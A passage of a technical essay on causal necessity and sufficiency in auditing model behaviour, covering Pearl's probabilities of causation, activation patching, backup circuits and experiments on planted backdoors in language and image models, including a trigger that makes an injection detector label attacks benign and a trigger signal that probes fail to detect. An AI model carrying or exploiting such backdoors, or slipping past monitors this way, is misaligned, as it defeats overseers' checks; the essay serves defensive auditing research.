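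Pearl applies the same formula to leukemia deaths among children in southern Utah, near the nuclear tests in Nevada. There were 30 deaths among 69,160 children with high exposure to fallout and 16 among 59,026 with low exposure, which gives a PN of about 0.375. This is the probability that an exposed child who died would have survived without the exposure, if radiation prevented no deaths and the two groups were otherwise comparable.

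### Rerunning the model on edited inputs

An auditor can rerun a model on the same prompt without t, whereas a court can't observe what would have happened to the same patient without the drug. If decoding is deterministic, the auditor can estimate PN by collecting prompts that contain t and produce harmful outputs, removing t from each, and calculating the share of outputs that become harmless. This estimate requires neither monotonicity nor bounds. The auditor still has to decide what replaces t, and how to treat random sampling if decoding isn't deterministic.

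*The Probability of Causation* (2017) illustrates the choice of replacement with the example of Ann, who took two aspirins. If she hadn't, she might have taken a different number, tried paracetamol, or lain down with a damp towel. What would have happened depends on which alternative we have in mind. Similarly, a user who didn't type t might have typed s. Suppose half of the users who give up t would switch to s. PN in testing then falls from 0.99 to 0.495, although the model is the same.

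Deleting only the phrase t measures how the model depends on t. Predicting what would happen if a developer blocked t also requires knowing what people would type instead. Features that tend to occur together also make "without t" ambiguous. If t is the first line of a template and s is the last, we have to decide whether "without t" means removing only the first line or the whole template.

The same paper points out that probabilities of causation for different factors can add up to more than 1. They are therefore not shares of responsibility. In testing, for example, t has a PN of 0.99 and q has a PN of 1.

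Suppose a model samples its answers randomly, and a prompt gets a harmful answer with probability 0.6 if it contains t and 0.3 if it doesn't. The log contains one answer to the version with t, and it is harmful. The model's probabilities don't determine whether that answer would have been harmless without t. Pearl proves that every value of PN within the bounds is consistent with some causal model, and here the bounds are 0.5 and 1.

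If the auditor reruns the prompt without t, using fresh randomness, the answer is harmless with probability 0.7. Galhotra and Halpern (2024), in *Intervention and Conditioning in Causal Bayesian Networks*, show that PN has a single value if the outcomes with and without the factor are independent in this way. They consider this assumption reasonable when we can observe everything that directly affects the outcome.

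An auditor can also reuse the original randomness. One way to sample a token is to add a random number from a Gumbel distribution to the model's score for each candidate and pick the candidate with the highest total. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) keeps these numbers fixed while changing the input. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) does the same to produce altered versions of student writing. If nobody saved the numbers, the method in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) can infer a set that would have produced the observed text.

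This way of sampling has a property called counterfactual stability. In an example from *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025), a model picks token A when the probabilities of A and B are 0.6 and 0.4. If a change raises A's probability to 0.7, the same random numbers can't produce B. Stability keeps the new text close to the old one, but it is an extra assumption. If the harmful and harmless answers in the earlier example were each a single token, PN would be 0.5 with the random numbers held fixed and 0.7 with fresh ones. Auditors who report PN for sampled outputs therefore have to report how they handled randomness in the reruns. This choice doesn't affect PN if a prompt counts as harmful whenever its probability of a harmful answer exceeds a threshold.

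### Necessity as the share of harm that contains the trigger

Watson, Gultchin, Taly and Floridi define necessity differently in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*. For them, the probability that t is necessary for harm is

*P(t present, given that the output is harmful)*

and the probability that it is sufficient is P(harmful, given that t is present). If we used t to predict harm, these would be the recall and the precision of the prediction.

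The two definitions of necessity correspond to the converse and the inverse of a conditional. If t is sufficient for harm, then "if t, then harm" is true. The converse is "if harm, then t", and the inverse is "if no t, then no harm". These two are logically equivalent, and both mean that harm requires t. However, their probabilistic versions, P(t | harm) and P(harmless | no t), can differ greatly. Watson and colleagues use the converse. They classify Pearl's PN with the inverse, because PN measures whether the absence of t is sufficient for the harmless outcome.

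| Measure for t | Testing | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Pearl's PN | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| Pearl's PS | 0.497 | 0.333 |
| Pearl's PNS | 0.495 | 0.25 |
| Watson's necessity, P(t given harm) | 0.990 | 0.020 |
| Watson's sufficiency, P(harm given t) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Inverse, P(harmless given no t) | 0.995 | 0.75 |

The last row is also the precision of the anchor "t absent" for a harmless output.

When t is exogenous and monotonicity holds, a formula connects the two measures of necessity:

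*P(t | harm) = 1 / [1 + (1 − PN) × P(no t) / P(t)]*

In testing, t is present in half the inputs, so the ratio P(no t)/P(t) is 1 and the two measures nearly agree. In deployment, t is present in only 1% of inputs, so the ratio is 99. Even if the chance of harm without t is modest, far more harmful inputs then lack t than contain it.

P(t | harm) is much closer to the necessity claim, which concerns harmful inputs that lack the trigger. PN leaves those inputs out of its calculation altogether. An invented lawsuit in Tian and Pearl shows how far apart the two can be. In an experiment, 16 of every 1,000 patients die if they receive a certain drug and 14 if they don't. Among patients who choose for themselves, 2 of every 1,000 users die and 28 of every 1,000 non-users. With equal numbers of users and non-users, the overall death rate is 0.015, and the lower bound on PN is

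*(0.015 − 0.014) / 0.001 = 1*

so every user who died would have lived without the drug. But 28 of the 30 deaths occurred without it, so P(drug | death) is only 0.067. In this example, terminally ill patients avoid the drug. The same thing can happen with a trigger if the phrases t and s never appear together. Removing t then always prevents the harm, and its PN is 1 no matter how much harm s causes.

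Even P(t | harm) = 1 shows only that harmful inputs without t have probability zero under the chosen distribution, which doesn't prove the strict claim that none exist. If the test distribution never includes s, the measure is 1 even though the input 0,1,1,0 is harmful. An estimate can also be 1 when the true value is lower, because a small sample may contain no exceptions. An attacker who searches for an exception may find one even if it is rare in ordinary traffic.

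The measure can still show whether an explanation is incomplete. Watson and colleagues extend it to a set of factors by counting the harmful inputs that satisfy at least one of them. Suppose an auditor of the four-feature model finds that t and q together guarantee harm. In deployment, this combination accounts for 2% of harmful inputs, so there must be another route to harm. Adding the combination of s and q raises the figure to 100%. Watson and colleagues' algorithm searches for all the minimal sufficient factors above a chosen threshold and reports how much of the outcome they cover. Because it goes through every subset of features, it suits data with only a few meaningful parts. In an experiment on spam, they reduced each email to about ten components, such as the sender and the subject line.

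### When either phrase would do

The input x′, which contains t, s and q, stays harmful if we remove only one of the two phrases. Under the "but-for" test, a factor causes a harm only if the harm would not have occurred without it, so neither phrase counts as a cause. The harm is overdetermined, and an investigator who tests one phrase at a time will conclude that neither is responsible.

Pearl discusses a firing squad with two perfect marksmen, A and B, who both shoot if the captain gives the signal. If the prisoner dies, A's shot has a PN of 0, because B's would have been enough. Its PS is 1. A shoots in every case where the prisoner dies, so P(A shoots | death) is 1. The necessity claim is therefore true even though PN is 0, which is the reverse of the drug example. The necessity claim is also true, with a PN of 0, for the trigger in the earlier template example, where only the other phrase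 causes harm.

In Mackie's account of causes, an INUS condition is an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition. Both t and s are INUS conditions, t as part of "t and q" and s as part of "s and q". So is q, even though every harmful input contains it, so knowing that a factor is an INUS condition doesn't settle whether harm requires it. To count t as a cause on a particular occasion, Mackie also required every sufficient condition without t to be absent. On x′, s and q are both present, so t doesn't count as a cause under his account, and by the same reasoning neither does s.

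Joseph Halpern and Pearl developed a definition of "actual causation" that handles such cases better. In the version they published in 2005, a factor is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. The factor and the outcome both occurred.
2. We can set some other variables so that removing the factor prevents the outcome. With the factor in place, the outcome must still occur when we make all or any of those changes.
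3. The proposed cause contains nothing superfluous.

For t on x′, the first condition holds. For the second, we set s to absent. Removing t then makes the output harmless, and with t present the output is harmful whether s is present or absent. A single feature contains nothing superfluous, so t is an actual cause. The same argument with s and t exchanged shows that s is also an actual cause. The feature q is one too, because it passes the but-for test without any changes to other features. The irrelevant feature p is not a cause, because removing it never changes the output.

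Halpern revised the definition in 2015 so that other variables can be held only at their actual values. Since s is present in x′, it has to stay when t is removed, so t alone no longer qualifies as a cause. The pair {t, s} is a cause, because removing both makes the output harmless. When features don't affect one another, the causes under the revised definition are the contrastive explanations, which for x′ are {q} and {t, s}.

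Both versions of the definition apply to a single input. On x, t is an actual cause under either version, but the input 0,1,1,0 is harmful and doesn't contain t. So even if t was an actual cause in every incident investigated so far, harm may still occur without it. The definitions are more useful for deciding which phrases in a harmful prompt to test further, and the 2005 version would have flagged s on x′.

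### Scores that combine necessity and sufficiency

Some recent methods look for features that are both necessary and sufficient. Bharti, Yi and Sulam (2025), in *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)*, start from a set S of features and two averages. One is the model's average output when the features in S keep their values and the rest vary at random. If it is close to the original output, S is sufficient. The other is the average output when the features in S vary and the rest keep their values. If it is close to the model's overall average, S is necessary. They then search for a small set that minimizes

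*α × (sufficiency gap) + (1 − α) × (necessity gap)*

where each gap is the distance between the two outputs being compared, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. If the total is ε, the sufficiency gap is at most ε/α and the necessity gap at most ε/(1 − α).

"Necessary" here means that without these features, the output is no more informative than an average one. A safety claim would require the output without them to be harmless. The four-feature model shows the difference, with a harmful output counted as 1 and a harmless one as 0. For the set {t, q} on x, keeping t and q guarantees harm, so the sufficiency gap is 0. In testing, letting t and q vary while s stays absent gives an average of 0.25, close to the overall average of 0.2525, so the necessity gap is only 0.0025. In deployment, the same change gives an average of 0.005 and a gap of 0.2475, because harm is much rarer than usual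 without s. Adding "s absent" to the set closes the gap. An explanation of a harmful output therefore scores better if it includes the absence of a phrase that could only have caused harm.

*Beyond Sufficiency* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026) adapts Pearl's measures to models that classify time series, such as heart recordings. Its method, TimePNS, selects parts of a recording as the explanation. It counts the selection as sufficient if the prediction stays the same when random values replace everything else, and as necessary if the prediction changes when random values replace the selection. The probabilities come from these random replacements, so they describe one recording and not a population of inputs.

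Replacing part of a recording with noise can produce something unrealistic, because later values normally depend on earlier ones. To avoid this, TimePNS first learns to select parts that preserve the prediction, and learns a model of hidden factors and how they influence one another over time. It then changes one hidden factor, works out the effects on the others, reconstructs the recording, and measures how much the classifier's confidence falls. It uses these falls to refine the original selection. This is one way to decide how other features should change along with the edited one, but its reliability depends on how accurate the learned model is.

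On three synthetic datasets where the decisive parts were known, Ma and colleagues measured how well each method ranked those parts above the rest, with 1 as a perfect score:

| Dataset | TimePNS | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| SeqComb-MV | 0.746 | 0.688 |
| LowVAR | 0.919 | 0.896 |
| FreqShapes | 0.857 | 0.832 |

TimePNS missed more of the decisive parts on SeqComb-MV, where its recall of 0.316 was lower than that of four of the six other methods. In a case study of one recording from an epilepsy dataset, TimePNS and two earlier methods, TimeX and TimeX++, each selected half of the time steps, and each selection was enough to preserve the prediction. Removing TimeX's selection lowered the classifier's confidence by only 0.001, compared with 0.514 for TimeX++ and 0.740 for TimePNS. The steps TimeX left out were evidently also enough for the prediction, much as s is enough on x′ when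 t is gone. The example shows why explanations should be tested for necessity as well as sufficiency. But a large fall in confidence on one recording doesn't show that the classifier never makes that prediction without the selected pattern.

### Carrying a measure over to a new distribution

PN and P(t | harm) change between testing and deployment, but as long as nobody updates the model, its output for each combination of features stays the same. If testers have recorded every feature that matters, they can keep a separate result for each combination and weight it by how often that combination occurs in deployment. In the four-feature model, this correctly changes PN from 0.99 to 0.50 and P(t | harm) from 0.990 to 0.020.

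The correction is unreliable when an important combination is rare in testing. Inputs with s but not t make up 0.5% of test inputs and 49.5% of deployment inputs, so each one in the test set has to count 99 times. A team with 200 test inputs would expect to have one such input, with only an even chance that it includes a relevant request. Deliberately writing prompts with s is better, but requires someone to have thought of s.

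Pearl proves that PN stays the same when an independent factor sometimes blocks the outcome, and that PS stays the same when independent alternative causes appear. In the four-feature model, the absence of q blocks the harm, so PN for t doesn't depend on how common relevant requests are. But PN does change when alternative causes become more common, and those causes are what threaten the necessity claim. P(t | harm) is even less stable because it also depends on how common the trigger is.

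Tian and Pearl add that their bounds can guide later decisions only if the unknown factors behind the data remain constant. They find this reasonable for a patient's genes but less so for an economy, where people keep reacting to new events. Users of a language model also react, and if a developer blocks t, some of them will try other phrases. P(t | harm) is safe from all such changes only if no input in the domain is harmful without t, in which case it is 1 under every distribution over that domain in which harm occurs. But to know that no such input exists, one has to establish the necessity claim itself.

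## Necessary and sufficient components inside a network

The explanations so far have been about properties of the input. Researchers also look inside a network for the components that produce a behavior, and call those necessary or sufficient. If a harmful behavior always passes through one component, an auditor could monitor that component without listing every phrase that might activate it. But most evidence about components comes from experiments on particular prompts, and these experiments, like deleting a phrase, can miss another route to the same output.

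### Activation patching

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which copy information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, and an MLP, which processes the information at each position separately. A component's activations are the numbers it computes on a given input. In activation patching, a researcher saves some activations from one run of the model, inserts them into a run on a different input, and checks how the output changes.

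*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". To find out where the model represents the landmark, we can run it on "The Louvre is in", save the activations, and insert them into the Colosseum run one component at a time. If the answer shifts toward "Paris", that component carries information about the landmark. This method won't find components that do the same thing on both prompts, such as those that detect English text.

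The experiment can copy an activation in either direction between a clean run, which shows the behavior, and a corrupted run, which does not. "Noising" puts a corrupted activation into the clean run to test whether the component's normal activation is necessary to maintain the behavior. "Denoising" puts a clean activation into the corrupted run to test whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behavior. Ablation, an older alternative to noising, sets the activation to zero or to its average over a dataset.

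"Sufficient" has a narrow meaning here, because the rest of the network is still running. In a made-up example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words. Restoring the neuron's activation is enough to bring back "Prize", but only because that activation already incorporates the head's output. Restoring the head alone does not bring back "Prize" if "Peace" is still corrupted.

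### AND gates and OR gates

Suppose that components A and B feed into C, and only C affects the output. If C is active only when A and B both are, noising either one breaks the behavior, so noising finds all three components. Denoising only A or only B has no effect, because the other is still corrupted, so denoising finds only C. If C is active when either A or B is, denoising finds all three components, but noising finds only C, because A and B can each replace the other.

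We can build the four-feature model as a network of this kind. Let T, S and Q be components that are active when t, s and q are present. The component E is active when T or S is active, and the output is harmful when E and Q are both active. The clean prompt x′ contains t, s and q. The corrupted prompt is either y, which contains only q, or an empty prompt with none of the features.

| Component | y's value put into x′ | x′'s value put into y | Empty prompt's value put into x′ | x′'s value put into the empty prompt |
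|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | still harmful | becomes harmful | still harmful | still harmless |
| S | still harmful | becomes harmful | still harmful | still harmless |
| E | becomes harmless | becomes harmful | becomes harmless | still harmless |
| Q | still harmful | still harmless | becomes harmless | still harmless |

When there are two redundant routes to harm, removing only one has no effect. An auditor who noised one component at a time on x′ would therefore miss both T and S, just as deleting one phrase at a time misses t and s. On x, the same auditor would find T necessary and S irrelevant. The table also shows how much the results depend on the corrupted prompt. Q seems irrelevant when that prompt is y, because y makes the same kind of request.

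*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) turns these observations into a general result about circuits, the sets of components and connections to which researchers attribute a behavior. It adds a third type of gate, the ADDER, in which each input contributes its own share to the total.

| Gate | Noising recovers | Denoising recovers |
|---|---|---|
| AND | all inputs | some inputs or none |
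| OR | some inputs or none | all inputs |
| ADDER | all inputs | all inputs |

Some searches leave a component out once its removal has had no effect. With an OR gate, such a search discards the first input it tries and then has to keep the second, so the search order determines which of the two routes it reports. The deletion algorithm for abductive explanations does the same on x′. Researchers also prefer small circuits, and Chen and colleagues prove that the smallest circuit that reproduces the model's output includes only one input of each OR gate. This preference therefore favors leaving out the backup route, which matters most for a necessity claim.

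To fix this, they search in both directions. A connection that only noising finds belongs to an AND gate, one that only denoising finds belongs to an OR gate, and one that both find belongs to an ADDER. On GPT-2 small, an early language model, removing one input of a supposed OR gate barely changed the output. The inputs of OR gates also came almost entirely from components with the same function, as expected of backups. But the sorting is reliable only if both searches return about the same number of connections, and the theoretical analysis assumes that each gate feeds directly into the output. That assumption fails in the four-feature network, where the OR gate feeds into an AND gate, so denoising T or S on the empty prompt finds nothing.

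### Backup components

Redundancy of this kind occurs in real language models. The best-studied case is indirect object identification, in which GPT-2 small has to complete "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three attention heads perform much of the computation. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model's score for "Mary" exceeds its score for "John" by 2.57, and that removing all three heads changes this margin by only 0.28 because eight other heads compensate. Removing both groups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

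Gong and colleagues prove that, while the primary components are intact, a backup can have the same activations as an irrelevant component and the same lack of effect when removed. The difference appears only after the primary components are removed. Their method, CoAx, therefore measures each component's effect with and without the primary components, and ranks components by how much the effect grows. On x′, removing S has no effect while T is active but makes the output harmless once T is gone. Removing a component that detects the irrelevant feature p would have no effect in either case.

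On GPT-2 small, CoAx ranks a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that uses only the intact model. CoAx needs only two measurements per candidate, whereas testing every pair of the model's 144 attention heads would take 10,296 experiments and testing every group of three would take 487,344. However, someone has to supply the primary components. When Gong and colleagues supplied other groups of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to 40%, which is worse than chance. CoAx can therefore find the backup to a known route, but it can't assure the auditor that every route has been found.

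There is some dispute about whether backups switch on. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that many are counterweights, which already oppose the main component in the intact model. Removing the main component takes away what they were opposing, so the behavior partly recovers. To test this, they had four language models judge statements true or false while varying the activity of the one or two neurons that carried more than half of the effect. On their scale, 1 is the normal activation, −1 is the activation on the opposite statement, and 0 is halfway between. A component that switches on should show no response until the signal falls below some level, but the response was nearly linear between −1 and 1. Of 81 downstream components, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of those were counterweights.

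An auditor has some chance of finding a counterweight without knowing what to remove first, because a counterweight has a measurable effect in the intact model. Gong and colleagues' proof shows only that perfectly dormant backups are possible. On the GPT-2 task, Ahmad and colleagues found that seven of the ten heads they could test followed the straight line, all seven as counterweights. But they chose the components in the other four models for their connection to words such as "true" and "false", so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. On either account, removing a component understates how much it normally contributes.

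Ahmad and colleagues also show that setting an activation to zero, or to its average, corresponds to a different point on their scale for each prompt, so "removal" is not a well-defined amount. The same procedure may therefore weaken the signal on one prompt and reverse it on another.

### Circuits with proofs

Patching experiments test a circuit on a finite number of inputs, with a particular choice of replacement activations. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, replace both with proofs. Let G be the full network and C a circuit within it. One guarantee covers a continuous region Z of inputs, with the components outside C held at fixed values such as zero:

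*for all z in Z: |f_C(z) − f_G(z)| ≤ δ*

The other covers every set of activations α that the components outside C could take on inputs in Z. For each reference input x,

*for all such α: |f_C(x, with the other components set to α) − f_G(x)| ≤ δ*

To check the first guarantee, they join the network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network and use a verifier to check whether the two outputs can differ by more than δ. They start from the whole network and remove components one at a time, as long as the guarantee still holds. For comparison, they run the same search, testing circuits on sample images instead of proving the guarantee, and then use the verifier to check whether the guarantee holds for those circuits over the whole region.

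| Dataset | Components in network | Average circuit size, sampled | Average circuit size, proved | Sampled circuits that held | Average time for proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 72 | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 50 minutes |
| MNIST (digits) | 31 | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 48 | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet (runways) | 8 | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 3 minutes |

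Standard patching did little better on the second guarantee. When the search set the other components to zero or to their averages, between 33% and 63% of the resulting circuits held for the full range of activations.

The proofs are sound, but the networks are tiny and the regions are small. Each circuit is proved for the regions around three images, and for digits, each pixel can vary by at most 0.01. When Hadad and colleagues raised that limit to 0.05, the average circuit contained 28.8 of the 31 neurons, so it was hardly simpler than the network. Like an abductive explanation of a harmful output, a circuit proved for a region around some harmful inputs establishes nothing about inputs without the trigger.

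### Four grades of minimality

Whether every component of a circuit is really needed depends on what "minimal" means. Hadad and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has two yes-or-no inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six components:

*v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂, v₆ = 0*

The symbol ⊕ stands for XOR, which gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. The network's output is the XOR of all six components. The duplicates cancel, so the output always equals x₂. These circuits all give the same output as the full network:

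| Grade | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | removing at least one of the components breaks the agreement | all six |
| Locally minimal | removing any single component breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | no smaller circuit inside this one agrees | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | no smaller circuit anywhere agrees | v₁ |

The paper's example of the weakest grade is the circuit of v₁ to v₅, but that circuit is also locally minimal, because removing any one of the five changes the output. The full set of six meets the weakest grade without being locally minimal, because v₆ can be removed without changing the output.

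In the example's full network, removing any one of v₁ to v₅ breaks the behavior, so all five would look necessary in an ablation study. But v₁ alone is enough, and so are v₂ and v₄ without v₁, which means no component is in every working circuit. Redundancy can therefore make important components look unnecessary under ablation, as with an OR gate, or make dispensable ones look necessary, as with XOR.

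Hadad and colleagues call a set of components a blocking set if no circuit can leave out all of them and still match the full network. Under suitable conditions, the smallest working circuit is the smallest set that contains at least one component from every blocking set. This is the same hitting-set duality that links abductive and contrastive explanations. A component is necessary in the strong sense that every working circuit contains it exactly when it forms a blocking set by itself. A blocking set with two members can express redundancy. For the harm on x′, with removed components set to their values on the empty prompt, {E} and {Q} are blocking sets. {T, S} is also a blocking set, although neither T nor S is one alone, and this is the internal version of "harm needs t or s".

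The duality requires that adding components to a working circuit never breaks it, a requirement the XOR network violates. Hadad and colleagues prove that the requirement is met if the circuit has both guarantees, the replacement activations cover at least the same inputs, and any mixture of activations from different inputs is one that some single input could produce. The last condition fails even in the four-feature network, because no input makes T active and E inactive. The search for blocking sets also grows quickly with their size. In the experiments it stopped at sets of three components, so it would have missed a behavior with four interchangeable routes.

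### Certified Circuits

The title of Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), *Certified Circuits*, could suggest a similar guarantee, but theirs concerns the dataset that researchers use to discover the circuit. Discovery methods often return a different circuit after small changes to their examples. Anani and colleagues repeatedly delete examples at random, rerun the discovery method, and keep only components that it selects almost every time. They then prove, with 99.9% confidence, that each decision to include or exclude a component would stay the same if someone added, removed or replaced up to r examples, where

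*r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋*

Here p is the probability of deleting each example, τ is the share of reruns that must agree, and the brackets mean rounding down. The main image experiments used p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, so r = 1. Larger datasets allowed values of r up to 59.

The method works on much larger networks than a verifier can handle. It also finds smaller circuits than the standard method, with 38% to 75% fewer connections at the same accuracy on three tasks in GPT-2 small. But a stable circuit can still miss a route. Suppose an auditor discovers a circuit from 1,000 harmful prompts that all contain t and lack s. Because S contributes nothing on these prompts, the method could certify that S is outside the circuit and would stay outside even if someone swapped in a few prompts with s.

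On ImageNet-A, a collection of difficult photographs, the full network was right 7% of the time and the certified circuits 94%. A circuit that does so much better than the network does not describe it faithfully. Anani and colleagues scored the circuit for each class only on images of that class, so a circuit that labeled everything "crocodile" would get a perfect score for crocodiles. This scoring tests whether the circuit is sufficient for the label. To claim that it is necessary, they would have to test it on images without crocodiles.

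### A language-switching trigger in Gaperon-8B

Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, applied patching to a trigger planted in Gaperon-8B, a 32-layer language model. During its initial training, the model's developers planted a harmless backdoor that makes it continue in French when three particular Latin words (nine tokens in all) follow an English text. For the corrupted runs, the researchers replaced the trigger tokens with random noise. They measured how far each patch shifted the model's predictions between French and English words.

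The behavior depended on the last position in the prompt. Corrupting the activations there, at any single layer, eliminated the preference for French. By layer 28, corrupting all the other trigger positions together had almost no effect. For the tested prompts, this is good evidence against a parallel route through other positions. However, a model of this type always predicts the next word from the last position, and Kulumba and colleagues acknowledge that corrupting it can also produce nonsense. The test therefore shows that the position is necessary for coherent output in general as well as for the trigger.

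As for sufficiency, restoring the last position recovered more and more of the French signal between layers 3 and 7, where attention heads gather information from the trigger words. No single head accounted for more than about 3% of the effect, and the top ten together accounted for 20–25%. Restoring the MLP in the final layer recovered about 62%, but the MLP's activation, like that of the neuron in the Nobel example, already reflects everything earlier layers have done.

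In between, the signal was hard to detect. Kulumba and colleagues trained simple classifiers called probes to tell French from English using the activations at each layer. In most of the middle and later layers, the probes classified triggered prompts as English, even though corrupting the same activations stopped the model from switching to French. A monitor that looked for signs of French would not have detected the backdoor until the last layer. The paper describes the signal as orthogonal (at right angles) to the model's normal direction for French. This description is less certain, because the researchers found no stable direction for French in layers 16 to 29, where the signal was hardest to detect.

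The choice of corruption affected some of the numbers. Random noise produced garbled text in six of ten cases, so the researchers repeated the main tests with common English words in place of the trigger. The overall pattern of results was the same, but restoring the last position at layer 3 recovered 47% of the signal instead of 1%. Corrupting the last position removed about 95% of the signal, compared with over 100% with noise.

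### Naming an internal state instead of a phrase

The Latin phrase isn't strictly necessary for the switch to French. Four of the five other word orders worked at least 96% of the time, compared with 98.9% for the original, and the fully reversed order worked 69.8% of the time. Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the model assembles each word separately and then adds up the results, largely regardless of order. If different phrases produce the same internal state, it may be better for the necessity claim to name that state:

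*For all x in D: if f(x) is harmful, then the network's internal state on x is in the set Z.*

In the four-feature network, "harm requires E to be active" is true for all sixteen inputs. An auditor could find E by studying x alone and then monitor it. This would catch harmful inputs that contain the second phrase even if nobody had thought of that phrase, whereas a list of known triggers would miss them.

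The claim must specify Z, however, and the last position at layer 15 is only a location. It has some activation on every prompt, so the auditor must say which activations count as the triggered state. This choice can make the claim trivial. The output depends entirely on the final layer's activations, so if Z is defined as the final-layer activations that produce harm, harm requires Z in every model, and the claim only restates that the output is harmful. An informative claim needs a state that occurs earlier and that the auditor can recognize without checking the output.

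The similar success rates are also only indirect evidence that the word orders share a state. A direct test would copy the last position's activation from a prompt with reordered words into an untriggered prompt, then check whether that activation falls in the same Z as the original trigger's.

Even a well-chosen state can be bypassed. Suppose the network also had a direct connection from S to the harmful output that didn't pass through E. Deactivating E on x, where s is absent, would still prevent the harm, and activating E on y would still cause harm, so E would pass both tests. But an input with s could produce harm through the direct connection even with E inactive. More patching on prompts without s wouldn't reveal this connection. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching results apply only to the prompts tested.

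Patching can also create combinations of activations that no prompt would produce. If we deactivate E on x, for example, T is active while E is not, which never happens on a real prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer patching in activations from real prompts to setting them to zero, because this disturbs the network less, but combining activations from two real prompts can still produce an impossible state. In Gaperon-8B, patching single MLPs in the middle layers seemed to push the output away from French, which Kulumba and colleagues attribute to a mismatch between the patched component and the rest of the network. A necessity claim is about the states that real inputs produce, so an effect that appears only in an impossible state neither supports nor refutes it.

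Updating the model may be more likely to invalidate a claim about an internal state than a claim about a phrase. Further training could move the triggered state to other activations without changing any output. The claim about the phrase would then be as true as before, but a monitor set to the old Z could miss every triggered prompt.

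## Experiments on models with planted triggers

Planted backdoors offer the best test of a claim that a trigger is necessary, because researchers know which trigger they trained the model to respond to. They can run the model on inputs that lack this trigger and count how often the harmful behavior appears anyway. In image classifiers, a directed search usually finds inputs that produce the behavior without the trigger. Some language-model backdoors are also activated by phrases nobody planted, while others are not activated even by close imitations of the trigger.

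### Measuring the behavior without the trigger

Besides the attack success rate, a test of necessity needs the rate of the same behavior on inputs without the trigger. One careful method is to run each prompt both with and without the trigger. In *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), backdoors with triggers such as "gallivanted" and "kerfuffle" produced their payloads on at least 87% of triggered prompts. The comparison set was the same 100 prompts with the trigger removed, so the two sets didn't differ in topic or phrasing.

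This can't reveal a second phrase that none of the prompts contains, and neither can comparing x with y in the four-feature model. The sample is also small, so even if the payload never appeared in responses to 100 untriggered prompts, its true rate on similar prompts could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence.

Some exceptions may have nothing to do with the backdoor. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, fine-tuned a small language model to flag prompt injections, texts that try to override a model's instructions. The planted backdoor makes the model call an injection benign if the prompt begins with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", a citation of an internet standard. With 25 poisoned training examples, the trigger worked on all 60 test injections. Without the trigger, the model still missed five of them. These failures count against the claim that the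 model misses injections only when the trigger is present, but they don't show that the backdoor responds to anything else, because a model trained without any poisoned examples also missed five.

### Alternative triggers in image classifiers

In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) searched much harder for exceptions. They planted backdoors in ResNet-18 and VGG-19 image classifiers, using the CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet datasets. Each backdoor made the model assign triggered images to one target class. The four kinds of trigger were a small white square in the corner, a faint overlay of another picture, a slight warping of the image, and a pattern generated separately for each image.

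They call a change to the input an alternative trigger if it differs from the planted one but activates the same backdoor. To look for such changes, they first measured what the planted trigger does inside the network. A classifier turns an image into a list of numbers, called features, before it chooses a class. The backdoor direction is

*d = (average features with the trigger − average features without it), rescaled to length 1*

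The search then altered each image to raise the target class's score and move the features along d, within a limit on how much any pixel could change. It succeeded on more than 90% of images in 18 of the 24 combinations of dataset, architecture and trigger, and the lowest rate was 63%. In 19 combinations, the alternatives worked more often than the planted trigger.

Abad and colleagues also tested models after attempts to repair them. On CIFAR-10, the repair method BAN cut the planted trigger's success rate to between 9% and 21%, where chance is about 10%, but alternative triggers still worked on 74% to 87% of images. After another method, NAD, the planted trigger worked 8% to 10% of the time and the alternatives 63% to 85%. Retesting the planted trigger shows only that it is no longer sufficient, so a developer who relied on that test would have wrongly thought either repair successful.

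### Are these ordinary adversarial examples?

One possible objection is that the search found only adversarial perturbations, which can fool almost any undefended image classifier, and that the backdoor may have played no part.

The backdoor direction, d, is the best evidence against this reply. When Abad and colleagues moved the features of 100 clean CIFAR-10 images along d, the average probability of the target class rose from about 7% to nearly 100%. Like a successful denoising experiment, this shows that the shift is sufficient to produce the behavior. The altered images also moved the features along d, as the planted trigger does.

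But some alignment with d is likely even without a backdoor. Abad and colleagues measured the features just before the network's last layer, where moving along d strongly raises the target class's score and has little effect on the others. An adversarial example aimed at the target class must also raise that class's score relative to the others, so it will probably move the features in a similar direction. At one point the paper defines the "backdoor region" as all features that the model assigns to the target class, which would include those of ordinary adversarial examples aimed at that class and correctly classified photographs of it.

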